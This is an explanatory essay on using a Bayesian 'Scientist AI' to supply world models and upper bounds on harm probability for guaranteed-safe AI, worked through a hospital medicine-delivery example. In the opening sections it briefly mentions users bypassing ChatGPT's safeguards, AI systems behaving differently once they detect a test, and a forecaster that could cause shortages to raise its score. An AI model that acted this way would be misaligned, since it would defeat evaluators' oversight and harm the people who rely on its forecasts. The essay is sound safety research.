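# Using a Bayesian Scientist AI to Supply World Models and Harm Bounds for Guaranteed-Safe AI

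## The two proposals and the gap one might fill for the other

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to building AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a mathematical proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Scientist AI is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's design for a system that explains observations and estimates how likely statements are to be true, but has no goals of its own to pursue in the world. Bengio co-wrote the founding papers of both. The two also look complementary, because a guarantee about how an AI system will affect the world requires a mathematical description of the world, and Scientist AI is meant to learn one.

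*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the first approach. It starts with the limits of testing. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for several months before its release, but users bypassed its safety precautions within a day. Testers can miss faults, and a capable system might behave differently once it detects a test. Other branches of engineering made their products safer by adding theory to testing. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Engineers have since used a deeper understanding of structures to bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

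### What a guaranteed-safe system consists of

Three components produce the guarantee. A *world model* describes mathematically what would happen if the system took a given action. A *safety specification* defines acceptable outcomes precisely enough to check. A *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model, and returns a proof, a probability bound or a comparable assurance. Under the definition, the specification should also encode the risks a society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and err on the pessimistic side where feasible.

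An AI system that controls deliveries of a medicine might be required not to let a hospital run out. A similar system already exists in Sierra Leone, where, according to Penn Today, researchers and the government built a tool that forecasts how much of each product a clinic will need and then computes how to distribute the limited national stock. In a pilot across five districts, consumption of the allocated products rose by 19%. That gain is an average over many clinics, whereas a guarantee would be a limit, known before delivery, on the chance that a particular hospital runs out.

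Say the hospital holds 60 doses and the AI proposes that the next truck arrive on day five. The toy world model contains two facts: the hospital never uses more than ten doses a day, and a truck due on day five has a 99.8% chance of arriving before the end of day six. The specification limits the chance of running out before the delivery to 1%. Sixty doses last at least six days, so the hospital can run out only if the truck hasn't arrived by the end of day six. The probability of that is 0.2%, which is within the limit, so the verifier passes the plan.

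In the formal definition, a world model is a function that takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. It returns a set because the modeller may be unable to justify any single distribution (Knightian uncertainty). The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every pair of world model and policy (a rule for choosing actions). The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the number falls in a permitted range. The AI that proposes the deliveries can be developed in any way, and can even be an opaque neural network, so long as its outputs have to pass the check.

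Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of their guarantees, from Level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to Level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. Level 6 is probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered when it stops, and Level 9 gives a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of failure is no higher than the stated one. They think strong guarantees need Level 8 or above.

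The proof holds only relative to the world model, so it can be valid and still fail in practice if the model's assumption about demand is false. If an outbreak pushes use to 20 doses a day, the 60 doses run out after three days, two days before the truck arrives. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for such errors. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. Then a policy that provably meets the specification for n steps relative to the model will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1% per day, this lower bound is about 97% for a proof that covers 30 days and 69% for one that covers a year. Someone also has to supply ε, which is itself a claim about the world.

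Pessimistic assumptions help. If a modeller assumes 15 doses a day, the modelled stock lasts only four days, so the plan fails and the AI has to bring the truck forward. But if the assumptions are pessimistic enough, no plan passes.

### Scientist AI in outline

Bengio's early 2024 blog post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* starts from the danger of an AI system that is confidently wrong about harm. Ordinary training tends to settle on one explanation of the data even when many others fit equally well. Bengio proposes keeping all the plausible explanations and rejecting an action if any of them implies major harm.

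A year later, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) made a fuller proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It divides the system into a world model, which generates cause-and-effect theories to explain observations, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. LawZero now develops the design. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the nonprofit in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. The current version, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), centres on a component called the Predictor.

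The Predictor takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the answer is 0.05. A language model also computes probabilities, but they are for which words come next in a text. The difference would matter for deliveries. A manager's email claiming that stocks are fine is evidence that the manager made the claim, and the Predictor is supposed to treat whether they are fine as an open question.

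The Predictor's lack of goals comes from how developers train it. If officials move trucks based on a system's forecasts, and the system scores higher whenever a shortage it forecast occurs, it could raise its score by issuing forecasts that cause shortages. The Predictor's training is meant to prevent this by rewarding fit to a fixed dataset and never the effects of an answer after deployment. The Predictor can still estimate the consequences of a delivery or of its own answer.

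Separate software proposes actions. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair a vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness, and the surrounding system compares those estimates with preset thresholds to decide whether to permit the patch. With a delivery plan instead of a patch, the arrangement starts to resemble a verifier that uses a world model.

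### How a Bayesian system weighs theories

A *theory*, in this setting, is one complete hypothesis about how the observed data come about. A Bayesian system gives every theory a probability before it takes the data into account, the *prior*, and a revised one afterwards, the *posterior*. Bengio suggests a prior that favours brevity: a theory that takes L bits to write down gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so that each extra bit halves it. Bayes' rule then gives the revision:

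P(theory | data) = P(theory) × P(data | theory) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all theories)

The term P(data | theory) is the *likelihood*, the probability of seeing these data if the theory were true. Bayes' rule shifts weight toward theories that made the data likely.

In the hospital example, a busy day is one on which staff use more than eight doses. The chance of a busy day is 10% under the theory "ordinary demand" and 40% under the theory "early outbreak". The second theory takes two more bits to state, so its prior is a quarter of the first one's. The hospital then has one busy day.

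| Theory | Prior | Likelihood of a busy day | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Risk of running out under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demand | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Early outbreak | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 3% |

Dividing each of the two products by their sum, 0.16, gives the posterior. After a single busy day, the two theories are equally probable.

The last column gives assumed figures for the same delivery plan as before. The system estimates the risk by averaging over the theories, weighting each by its current probability. Before the busy day the average was 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 3%, or 0.76%, inside the 1% limit. Afterwards it is 1.6%, so the plan no longer meets the limit. A system that had adopted only the likelier theory at the start would still estimate the risk at 0.2% and send the truck on day five. Avoiding that kind of overconfidence is the main safety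 advantage that Bengio and colleagues claim for the Bayesian approach in the 2025 proposal.

Instead of averaging, a more cautious operator would use the 3% figure, the highest under any theory that remains plausible, and would have stopped the plan even before the busy day. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into upper bounds on the true probability of harm.

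Neither method can help with a possibility that no theory contains. If the only bridge on the road to the hospital is about to fail, and both theories leave out bridges, no run of busy or quiet days will shift any weight towards that danger. Bengio addresses this by admitting an enormous range of theories, in principle any that a computer program can express. The exact calculation then becomes intractable, so a neural network has to approximate it.

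### Where the world model is supposed to come from

Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines, suit the verifier's job. They can prove that a delivery plan meets a specification relative to a model, but not that the model's account of demand is true.

Engineers can write a world model by hand where they know or control the operating environment, as they have done for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will be possible for AI systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. They conclude that the difficult parts of the model have to come from machine learning or some other automatic method. In a model of medicine deliveries, engineers could easily write down the stock in a depot and the capacity of a truck, but demand is harder to model because it depends on disease, weather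 and how people behave when frightened.

This creates a problem, because many learned models are confidently wrong in novel situations, where a hospital most needs the guarantee. They propose Bayesian inference over many candidate world models as a remedy in principle, and they cite Bengio's work for a fuller account. This approach would reach Level 2 on their 0-to-5 scale for world models. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the models fully. Level 4 requires proof that the models are sound abstractions of physical law, and a learned model could reach it only by passing additional checks.

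Sceptics may object that the world is too complex to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This last argument is weaker than it seems, because accurate knowledge in a neural network's weights is not yet a model that an outsider can audit or a verifier can use.

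In their 2024 paper on Bayesian oracles, Bengio and colleagues explicitly propose how the two proposals fit together. The theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities, serve as the world model. The specification is a yes-or-no variable H, which equals 1 when harm occurs; in the delivery example, H = 1 if the hospital's stock reaches zero. The verifier compares an upper bound on the probability that H = 1 with an acceptable level of risk. Bengio and colleagues also call it an open question whether and how anyone can realise the guaranteed-safe programme.

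The learned object may not be a usable world model. A world model is formally defined as a function from states and actions to possible next states, whereas the Predictor returns probabilities for statements, which may or may not be enough for a proof about a month of deliveries. The safety result in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues is also relative to the posterior. The paper leaves open whether finite data would be enough for that posterior to capture the relevant hazards, so it could miss an outbreak unlike any on record.

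An estimate of risk may count as a verifier under the 2024 definition, which accepts an asymptotic guarantee, meaning one that becomes exact only as computing resources grow without limit. But the same paper puts asymptotic inference at Level 6, two levels below what it requires for a strong guarantee. A hospital needs an answer after a finite amount of computation, and some idea of how far off that answer could be.

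It is unclear whether anyone can specify harm well enough. A specification about stock levels is easy to write, but it would miss the injury to patients if a hospital avoided running out by halving each dose. Bengio and colleagues would allow a description of harm in natural language and treat the competing interpretations as further uncertainty in the posterior, whereas formal verification ordinarily starts from a specification with one fixed meaning.

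Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof, even if finding the proof takes a large and opaque AI system. Nobody has a comparably short program for confirming that a neural network's estimate of 0.2% is correct. Lu and Bengio therefore surround the Predictor with independent verifiers, conventional software controls and monitoring, which raises the question of what those verifiers would compare its estimates with.

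## Learning the world model by Bayesian inference

Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to cover the safety-relevant effects of an action, err on the pessimistic side, and describe the world finely enough to express the specification. A model that tracks only the national stock of a medicine can't show whether one hospital runs out. People should be able to audit the model, or at least monitor the relevant parts while the system runs, so it has to record where each part applies and how uncertain that part is. The model doesn't have to be complete, so a delivery model can leave out the chemistry of the medicine unless the specification mentions spoilage.

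These demands are hardest to meet together when the model includes people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, since a highly accurate one would amount to a human-level AI. They suggest that the model list what a person might do, without probabilities, and that the verifier check the plan against every possibility. For example, the model might specify only that a nurse takes between zero and 15 doses from the cupboard each day. An auditor can easily understand that assumption, and it errs on the side of caution, but it doesn't indicate which days are likely to be bad. A Bayesian model provides that information but doesn't have the same built-in caution.

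### The ladder of world models

Dalrymple and colleagues place kinds of world model on a scale of how much safety each would bring if engineers managed to build it. The right-hand column applies the scale to medicine deliveries.

| Level | World model | In the delivery example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the code. | A neural network turns stock records straight into truck orders. |
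| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | A network generates plausible future stock figures, with no visible reasons. |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models | A network writes out theories of demand, and testers check that it gives enough credence to a published epidemic model. |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Epidemiologists and logisticians have read and approved every assumption. |
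| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Engineers have derived the warming of a refrigerated truck from thermodynamics. |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world. | The software never orders more doses than its own database lists. |

A model is a *sound abstraction* if it allows for everything that the detailed system could do. Suppose a model describes a hospital's stock only as "full", "low" or "empty". If the real stock can fall from full to empty in one day, a sound model has to allow that jump. A proof that the model never reaches "empty" therefore also holds for the real stock. The model may also allow jumps that never happen, which makes it pessimistic. We can't answer most questions about medicine from physics alone. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce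 from physical laws, so someone has to infer them from data.

One system can combine world models from several levels. Engineers might model a temperature sensor at Level 5 and patients' behaviour at a much lower level. Dalrymple and colleagues expect social phenomena to need these weaker, lower-level models.

By their account, Bayesian induction would reach Level 2, and Level 4 differs from Level 2 mainly in requiring the additional checks. More data and computation can make a learned model more accurate, but they don't produce an audit or a proof.

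A second route is to have language models write *probabilistic programs*, which make random choices so that each run simulates one way events might go. A program for the hospital might randomly choose the number of patients each morning, subtract their doses and move the truck along its road. These programs are often readable because the language model learned from code that people wrote. Dalrymple and colleagues put them at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them, and say the main difficulty is predictive accuracy. Bayesian inference could help with this by weighing many candidate programs against the evidence.

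### How a system could learn a posterior over theories

Suppose a health ministry publishes warnings of medicine shortages, and in its records, warnings and busy days at the hospital tend to occur together. Three simple theories are that the two are unrelated, that warnings cause busy days because people rush to collect their medicine, and that busy days cause warnings. A *causal graph* is a diagram of one such theory, with an arrow from cause to effect and no loops.

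If the products of prior and likelihood for these theories are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 2, Bayes' rule gives posterior probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. The two causal theories are equally probable because passive records often can't reveal the direction of an arrow. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) gives this as a reason to learn a distribution over graphs instead of choosing one. The direction matters a great deal when choosing an action, because postponing a warning will reduce demand if warnings cause busy days but not if busy days cause warnings.

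Exact induction is difficult because the sum in Bayes' rule runs over every theory. Two variables allow three causal graphs, five allow 29,281, ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸, and twenty allow more than 10⁷². If theories are computer programs, there are infinitely many possible theories. Answering a question under each theory usually requires a second sum, over the possible values of relevant facts that the question leaves out. For example, to infer the chance of an outbreak from one busy day, the system also has to consider a festival, a closed clinic nearby and any other unmentioned cause. Twenty such yes-or-no factors have more than a million combinations.

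The classic way to avoid computing the first sum is *Markov chain Monte Carlo*. A program moves at random from one theory to a similar one, and it accepts or rejects each move by comparing the two theories' products of prior and likelihood. The sum cancels out of this comparison, so the program never has to compute it. But if the good theories lie far apart, with poor ones in between, the program can spend a very long time near the first good theory it finds. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues consider the method too slow and inaccurate for their purpose and prefer to train a neural network in advance. With this approach, called *amortised inference*, most of the computation is done once, during training, and each later answer takes little more.

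Their leading candidate is the *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, which builds an object step by step and learns to produce each possible object in proportion to a score. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters with a Single Generative Flow Network* (2023) describes how a version called DAG-GFlowNet builds causal graphs. The network starts with no arrows. At each step it either adds one arrow that doesn't create a loop, or stops. The score R(G) of a graph G is its prior times its likelihood. Training tries to satisfy the following equation for every graph G and every graph G′ that has one more arrow:

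R(G′) × P_B(G | G′) × P(stop | G) = R(G) × P(G′ | G) × P(stop | G′)

Here P(G′ | G) is the network's probability of adding that arrow, and P(stop | G) is its probability of stopping at G. P_B(G | G′) comes from a fixed rule for tracing a graph backwards. For example, if G′ has three arrows, the rule can treat each as equally likely to have been added last, so P_B(G | G′) = 1/3.

In the warnings example, the network should stop immediately with probability 1/5, or add either of the two possible arrows, each with probability 2/5, and then stop. For the graph in which warnings cause busy days, the equation holds because the left side is 2 × 1 × 1/5 and the right side is 1 × 2/5 × 1, which both equal 2/5. The equation doesn't include the total over all graphs, but a network that satisfies it everywhere still produces every graph with exactly its posterior probability.

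A real network satisfies this condition only approximately, and training can visit only a tiny share of the graphs. Bengio and colleagues compare the task to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. Regularities in the terrain help in guessing where the next mountain might be, but they don't guarantee that all the mountains have been found. They suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories as starting points, so that it at least won't overlook an explanation that people have already proposed. This helps with known diseases, but not with dangers that nobody has theorised about.

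*Sequential Monte Carlo* is a different approach that suits probabilistic programs. The system might begin with 1,000 candidate programs. Each day it multiplies each program's weight by the probability that the program gave to that day's demand. It then drops the programs with little weight and copies those with more, often with small changes. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this method converges on the true posterior as the number of candidates grows. With a finite number, a long quiet season could eliminate every program that contains an outbreak just before one begins. They also note that the two methods can be combined, with a neural network proposing programs and training on those that survive. To keep the theories readable, the system could favour those that can be translated into ordinary language and back with little error.

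### What the tests on small graphs show

Researchers have mostly tested GFlowNets for this purpose on small causal graphs, where they can calculate the exact posterior. Tristan Deleu, Bengio and colleagues introduced DAG-GFlowNet in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022). They generated data from 20 networks of five variables and calculated the exact posterior by scoring all 29,281 possible graphs. DAG-GFlowNet's probabilities for features such as a particular arrow were very close to the exact ones.

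Deleu and colleagues also tested it on 25 randomly generated datasets with 20 variables each, measuring how close the sampled graphs were to the graph that generated the data. This is a useful test of discovery but a weaker test of a safety model, because a system could score well by settling on one good graph and ignoring the alternatives that a Bayesian method is used to capture.

A later comparison, *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* (2025), was less favourable to DAG-GFlowNet. It tested the method against other samplers on standard datasets with at most 20 variables, few enough for specialised algorithms to compute exact posteriors. DAG-GFlowNet trained for about 30 minutes and then produced 1,000 graphs fairly quickly. Its best runs gave good estimates for ASIA, a textbook network of eight variables about lung disease, but not for SACHS, which describes 11 molecules in human immune cells.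 The test used one implementation of a 2022 method, so a newer one might succeed. But a model of a national medicine supply would need far more than 11 variables, and without the exact posterior, a user would have had no simple way to see that the estimates were poor.

Other work from 2025 is at a similar scale. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents* addresses mode collapse, in which a network keeps producing a few good solutions and misses the rest. It adds a second network that searches where the first one makes large errors. None of the three algorithms it compares consistently beat the others on graphs of five to eight variables. *gfnx*, a software library for training GFlowNets quickly, includes a benchmark with 20 random networks and 100 observations from each, again chosen so that the exact posterior is available.

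Some researchers simplify the posterior so that they can handle larger problems. *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (2025) presents a method for choosing informative experiments that gives each possible arrow its own probability. One shared network computes all the probabilities from the full history, but the output doesn't show which arrows occur together. In the example of the warnings, each arrow has a probability of 40%. Treating them as independent would give "no arrow" a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, when the right figure is 20%. It would also put 16% on having both arrows, which would make a loop. The paper leaves a joint distribution to future work because it would take more computation.

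A graph alone is also an incomplete theory. An arrow from warnings to busy days doesn't show whether a warning brings in two extra patients or two hundred, and a verifier needs that number. Deleu's thesis *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) explains that learning only the graph excludes many realistic mechanisms, such as those that only a neural network can describe. The thesis presents two ways to learn the arrows and the numbers together, one of which uses a single GFlowNet for both.

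The case for amortised inference over Markov chain Monte Carlo is therefore mainly about speed. *From topology learning to graph generation* (2026) describes GFlowNets as often exploring the posterior substantially faster while keeping the samples diverse. Speed matters for a system that has to answer thousands of questions, but a guarantee also needs a known limit on the error, and the tests supply one only where someone can compute the exact answer anyway. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried these methods only on specialised theories, which were short enough for a network far smaller than those of leading AI systems to generate. They added that no one had yet shown how to scale the methods up.

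### The 2025 design writes theories

In the 2025 proposal, the world model is a generator of this kind. Each sample is a piece of a causal theory: a few statements about the world, whether each is true, and which of them directly cause which others. The inference machine is a second neural network that learns from events simulated with those theories. It is supposed to average the answer to a question, such as whether the hospital will run out, over all the plausible theories without listing them.

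Bengio and colleagues separate the two because describing how something works can be far easier than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo surpassed human players by training on games it generated from the rules. Similarly, a system that had learned the main causes of demand could simulate a thousand outbreaks and train on them, even if its records contained only two. They argue that this would need far less real data than ordinary training. It would also make any error in the theories more damaging, since every simulated outbreak would repeat it.

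Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI with limited computing power to end up with many *partial theories*, each covering some aspects of the world under some conditions, rather than one theory of everything. Chemists are in a similar position. Quantum physics covers chemistry in principle, but nobody can use it to calculate how a large molecule will behave, so chemists use approximations that work in a narrower field. Partial theories fit the guaranteed-safe framework quite well, because Dalrymple and colleagues also imagine building large models out of smaller ones, much as science treats a fluid as molecules and a molecule as atoms. Under both proposals, someone has to establish where each partial theory stops being reliable, since a theory of demand that holds in an ordinary rainy season, for example, may fail in a flood.

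The preference for theories that need little computation creates a safety problem. To judge a theory, the system has to estimate how probable the theory makes the data, and it may use the inference machine for that. According to Bengio and colleagues, the estimate will tend to be too low for a detailed theory that is computationally demanding to simulate, so that theory will get too little weight. They present this mostly as a sensible adaptation to limited computing power. But a theory of how an epidemic spreads between villages is detailed and demanding to simulate, while "demand will stay about the same" takes little computation. The approximation could push the posterior towards the reassuring theory even when the evidence doesn't favour it.

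Despite these problems, the 2025 design closely matches the description of Level 2. One of its components outputs causal theories, and testers could check how much credence it gives to models from the scientific literature.

### The 2026 design answers queries

The July 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues uses causal theories in its mathematics but has no component that lists them. A causal model is a program that takes the name of a variable and returns that variable's direct causes and the rule that connects them to it. The prior gives every such program a positive probability, and updating on the data gives the posterior. The Predictor then learns to approximate what this posterior implies for any statement in ordinary language, mathematics or code. Bengio and colleagues note that in practice the Predictor will never represent one fully consistent probability distribution.

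The *Explainer*, a second trained component, proposes unobserved statements that might help answer a question. Suppose the question is whether the hospital will run out before the truck arrives. The Explainer might propose "an outbreak has begun". If the Predictor gives that statement a probability of 50%, the earlier risks of 3% with an outbreak and 0.2% without one again average 1.6%. The Explainer might then propose "the bridge is closed". If the Predictor gives this a probability of 3%, and puts the risk at 60% with the bridge closed and 0.6% with it open, the average is 2.4%. The system returns the mean of the two results, 2%, and can attach the proposed statements as an *explanation trace*.

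A perfectly consistent Predictor would give the same number by both routes, so the gap between 1.6% and 2.4% shows an error that a single unexplained answer would have hidden. Agreement would be weaker evidence of correctness, because both routes depend on the same network. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to use computation efficiently, not as an independent source of truth.

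The data also take a different form. Before training, a process called *contextualisation* sorts every record into one of two kinds. Direct measurements, outputs of executed computations and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that somebody said something, with the source, place and date. "The bridge is open" becomes "the district office reported on 3 March that the bridge was open", which is true even if the bridge had collapsed. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio calls this step "truthification" and says it will cover the same data that developers use to train today's leading models. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a network to report what it has learned.)

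Whenever a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its proposals. The Predictor must then estimate whether the bridge was open, not just whether an official would say it was. Bengio and colleagues assume that one fact about the bridge will explain the official report, the drivers' logs and the late deliveries more simply than a separate story for each. They suggest testing this assumption by checking whether the answer stays the same under paraphrase or translation, whether contradictory statements get compatible probabilities, and whether the system distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X".

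For a safety model, this treatment of data improves on the 2025 proposal, which drew the same distinction but described no such pipeline. The improvement matters because much of what is known about a supply chain, for example, comes from people with reasons to distort the truth. But the 2026 paper gives requirements for contextualisation but no algorithm, and it reports no experiments. Its case for accuracy assumes that the Predictor approaches the posterior as training continues, but gives no rate of convergence. It also requires every future event to follow a mechanism that has already operated. This requirement is reasonable for the laws of physics, but harder to apply to how a population will respond to a new disease.

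### Which rung the Predictor occupies

On its own, the Predictor is closest to Level 1. It answers questions about outcomes, but the user sees only a probability. The Explainer moves the design towards Level 2, because its proposals can include causal structure. In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's overview of the project, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say the Explainer extracts "interpretable fragments of a world model" and describe a full causal world model as their ultimate aim.

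The Level 2 test is also awkward to apply to the 2026 design. A tester would want to ask how much credence the system gives to a whole causal model, such as a published epidemic model, but in the basic version of the mathematics users can only ask about statements. Bengio and colleagues note that they could extend the query language to include causal models. Until then, a tester could ask about individual claims from the epidemic model, such as whether cases double every five days, but would learn less about how the claims fit together.

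LawZero's research page describes the Scientist AI's predictions as "transparent, auditable and verifiable". Given an explanation trace, a doctor could object that it ignores a known side effect, a statistician could compare past estimates with what happened, and anyone could check the arithmetic. But an auditor couldn't confirm that the trace contains every consideration that matters. The trace for the hospital mentions an outbreak and a bridge, but nothing in it would show that it had left out a drivers' strike. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues expected the inference machine's quick answers to be often more precise than its explanations and generally impossible to interpret. There is also the problem of whether to trust the network behind the trace.

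With a Level 3 model, the experts read the same object that the verifier uses. If they approve a program for hospital demand and the verifier runs it, the calculation cannot include any other source of demand. With the Predictor, they would approve an explanation, but the verifier would rely on a neural network.

### Exporting a model that a verifier can load

One way to close that gap is to build a model from the Predictor's answers to many queries. Say the hospital holds between 0 and 60 doses, and each day the AI either sends a truck or doesn't. With 61 stock levels and two actions, there are 122 possible situations. For each one, engineers could query the Predictor for the probability of each of the 61 possible stock levels the next day. After 7,442 queries they would have a complete table, which existing verification software can use to compute the chance of the stock ever reaching zero.

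The table grows quickly with the size of the system. Ten hospitals have about 7 × 10¹⁷ combinations of stock levels. Ten small tables would be enough if each hospital's stock depended only on its own deliveries, but that assumption is a causal claim, and an outbreak across the district would make it false.

A subtler problem is that averaging can understate the risk of several busy days in a row, which is when hospitals run out. After the first busy day in the earlier example, ordinary demand and an early outbreak were equally probable, with a 10% and a 40% chance of another busy day. The Predictor should therefore give a 25% chance for tomorrow. If engineers put 25% into the table for every day, the model gives three busy days in a row a probability of 1.6%. The right figure is the average of 0.1³ and 0.4³, which is 3.25%. The table understates the risk by about half because it treats the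 days as independent, when one busy day makes the next more likely.

Engineers could avoid this by including past days in each question, but if each day is either busy or quiet, 30 days have more than a billion possible histories. Small errors also add up. If each day's probabilities in the table are off by as much as 0.1 percentage points in total, the estimate for a month could be off by almost three percentage points, and the specification allows a risk of only 1%.

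It would be better to export the theories themselves, each as a separate probabilistic program, and let the verifier analyse them one by one. The 2025 design suits this because it already generates pieces of causal models. The 2026 design defines its causal models as programs, but a complete one would cover every statement in the language, so the export would have to be a partial theory covering only the variables that matter for deliveries. Neither proposal describes a procedure for this, although the necessary parts have been proposed. Engineers would fix the variables and actions, the Explainer or a language model would write candidate programs, and sequential Monte Carlo would weigh them against the records. Experts would then audit the programs that kept a substantial weight, which could raise them to Level 3.

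The verification software would still limit what the programs can contain. A rule such as "demand rises if people are worried" needs a measurable definition of worry. As a last resort, Bengio and colleagues also allow theories that include the settings of a specialised neural network, though experts would find these hard to audit. Each program would need an explicit statement of where it applies, so that the verifier doesn't use a dry-season theory during a flood.

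The export would leave out some theories, and the verifier has to allow for them. The cautious assumption is that the hospital is certain to run out under every omitted theory. Suppose the exported programs give an average risk of 0.76% and hold 99.5% of the posterior probability. The total risk could then be as high as 0.995 × 0.76% + 0.5%, or about 1.26%, which exceeds the 1% limit, so the plan fails. It would pass only if the omitted theories held less than about 0.24% of the posterior.

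Engineers could try to check this by drawing new theories from the generator. If about 1,250 independent draws produced nothing outside the exported set, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the generator gives the missing theories less than 0.24% probability in total. But this bound applies only to the generator's distribution, which may differ from the true posterior. If training never found a whole family of outbreak theories, none of them would appear in the draws, however much probability they have in the true posterior. The engineers would need a separate limit on the difference between the generator's distribution and the true posterior, and the tests on small graphs provide one only where the posterior can be computed exactly.

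## Deriving an upper bound on the probability of harm

Even with an exact posterior, the average risk can be lower than the true risk. In the hospital example, the average risk of running out was 1.6% after one busy day, but the true risk is 3% if an outbreak has begun. Bengio and colleagues addressed this gap in their 2024 paper on Bayesian oracles, presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025. They wanted an upper bound on the true risk that a system could calculate from its posterior without knowing which theory is true.

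Bengio and colleagues explain the idea with a committee of wise people. Every member has a theory that fits the available data equally well, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the risk, the other estimates can pull the average below the correct one. If it adopts the highest estimate instead, the true risk can't be higher, because one of the estimates is correct.

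In practice, some theories fit the data better than others, and if the set of theories is large enough, at least one will predict disaster for any given action. The bound should therefore use the highest probability of harm given by any theory that is still plausible. The proofs establish how implausible a theory has to become before we can safely ignore it.

The prior probability of a theory τ is P(τ), and its posterior probability after t observations is P_t(τ). The probability of harm under τ if the system takes the proposed action in the current situation is h(τ). The aim is to find an upper bound on h(τ*), where τ* is the true theory.

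### Independent data

The simpler result covers data that are *independent and identically distributed*, meaning each observation is a fresh draw from the same distribution, like repeated rolls of one die. Evidence for the true theory then builds up steadily. In the hospital example, a busy day has a 40% chance during an outbreak and a 10% chance otherwise, so each busy day multiplies the odds of an outbreak by 4, and each quiet day multiplies them by 2/3. If there is an outbreak, ten typical days include four busy ones and multiply the odds by 4⁴ × (2/3)⁶, or about 22. Thirty typical days multiply them by about 11,000.

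The same thing happens with any two theories that make different predictions. On average, each observation adds a fixed positive amount to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true theory. This amount is the *relative entropy* between the two theories, which measures how much their predictions differ. A few unusual observations can mislead the system, but with enough observations the odds will favour the true theory.

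Proposition 3.1 of the 2024 paper extends this to a collection of theories. It assumes that the theories are *countable*, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, that no two make identical predictions, and that the true theory has a positive prior. Then, with probability 1, the posterior of the true theory tends to 1, so from some point on the true theory is always the most probable.

To prove that the posterior converges on the true theory, Bengio and colleagues use a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. Comparing theories in pairs isn't enough, because the true theory may have infinitely many rivals. Doob showed that if the true theory is drawn at random from the prior, the posterior converges on it with probability 1. The theories for which convergence fails must therefore have a total prior of zero. So in a countable collection, the posterior converges on the true theory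 with probability 1 whenever that theory has a positive prior.

The bound on harm, Proposition 3.3, follows in one line. For each theory, multiply the posterior by the probability of harm, and let τ′ be the theory with the largest product. After enough data,

P_t(τ*) × h(τ′) ≥ P_t(τ′) × h(τ′) ≥ P_t(τ*) × h(τ*)

The first inequality holds because the true theory is by now the most probable, and the second because τ′ has the largest product. Dividing both ends by P_t(τ*) gives h(τ*) ≤ h(τ′), so the true risk is no higher than the risk under the cautious theory τ′.

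The paper gives no general figure for how much data is enough. The amount depends on the true theory, its rivals and luck. If one theory puts the chance of a busy day at 10% and another at 10.1%, daily records would typically take more than 1,000 years to shift the odds between them by a factor of ten, and the two theories could still give very different probabilities of harm. Bengio and colleagues note that a rate of convergence would follow from extra assumptions, such as a common limit on how much the strength of the evidence varies from one observation to the next. Without such assumptions, an operator can't tell from the data whether the proposition applies yet.

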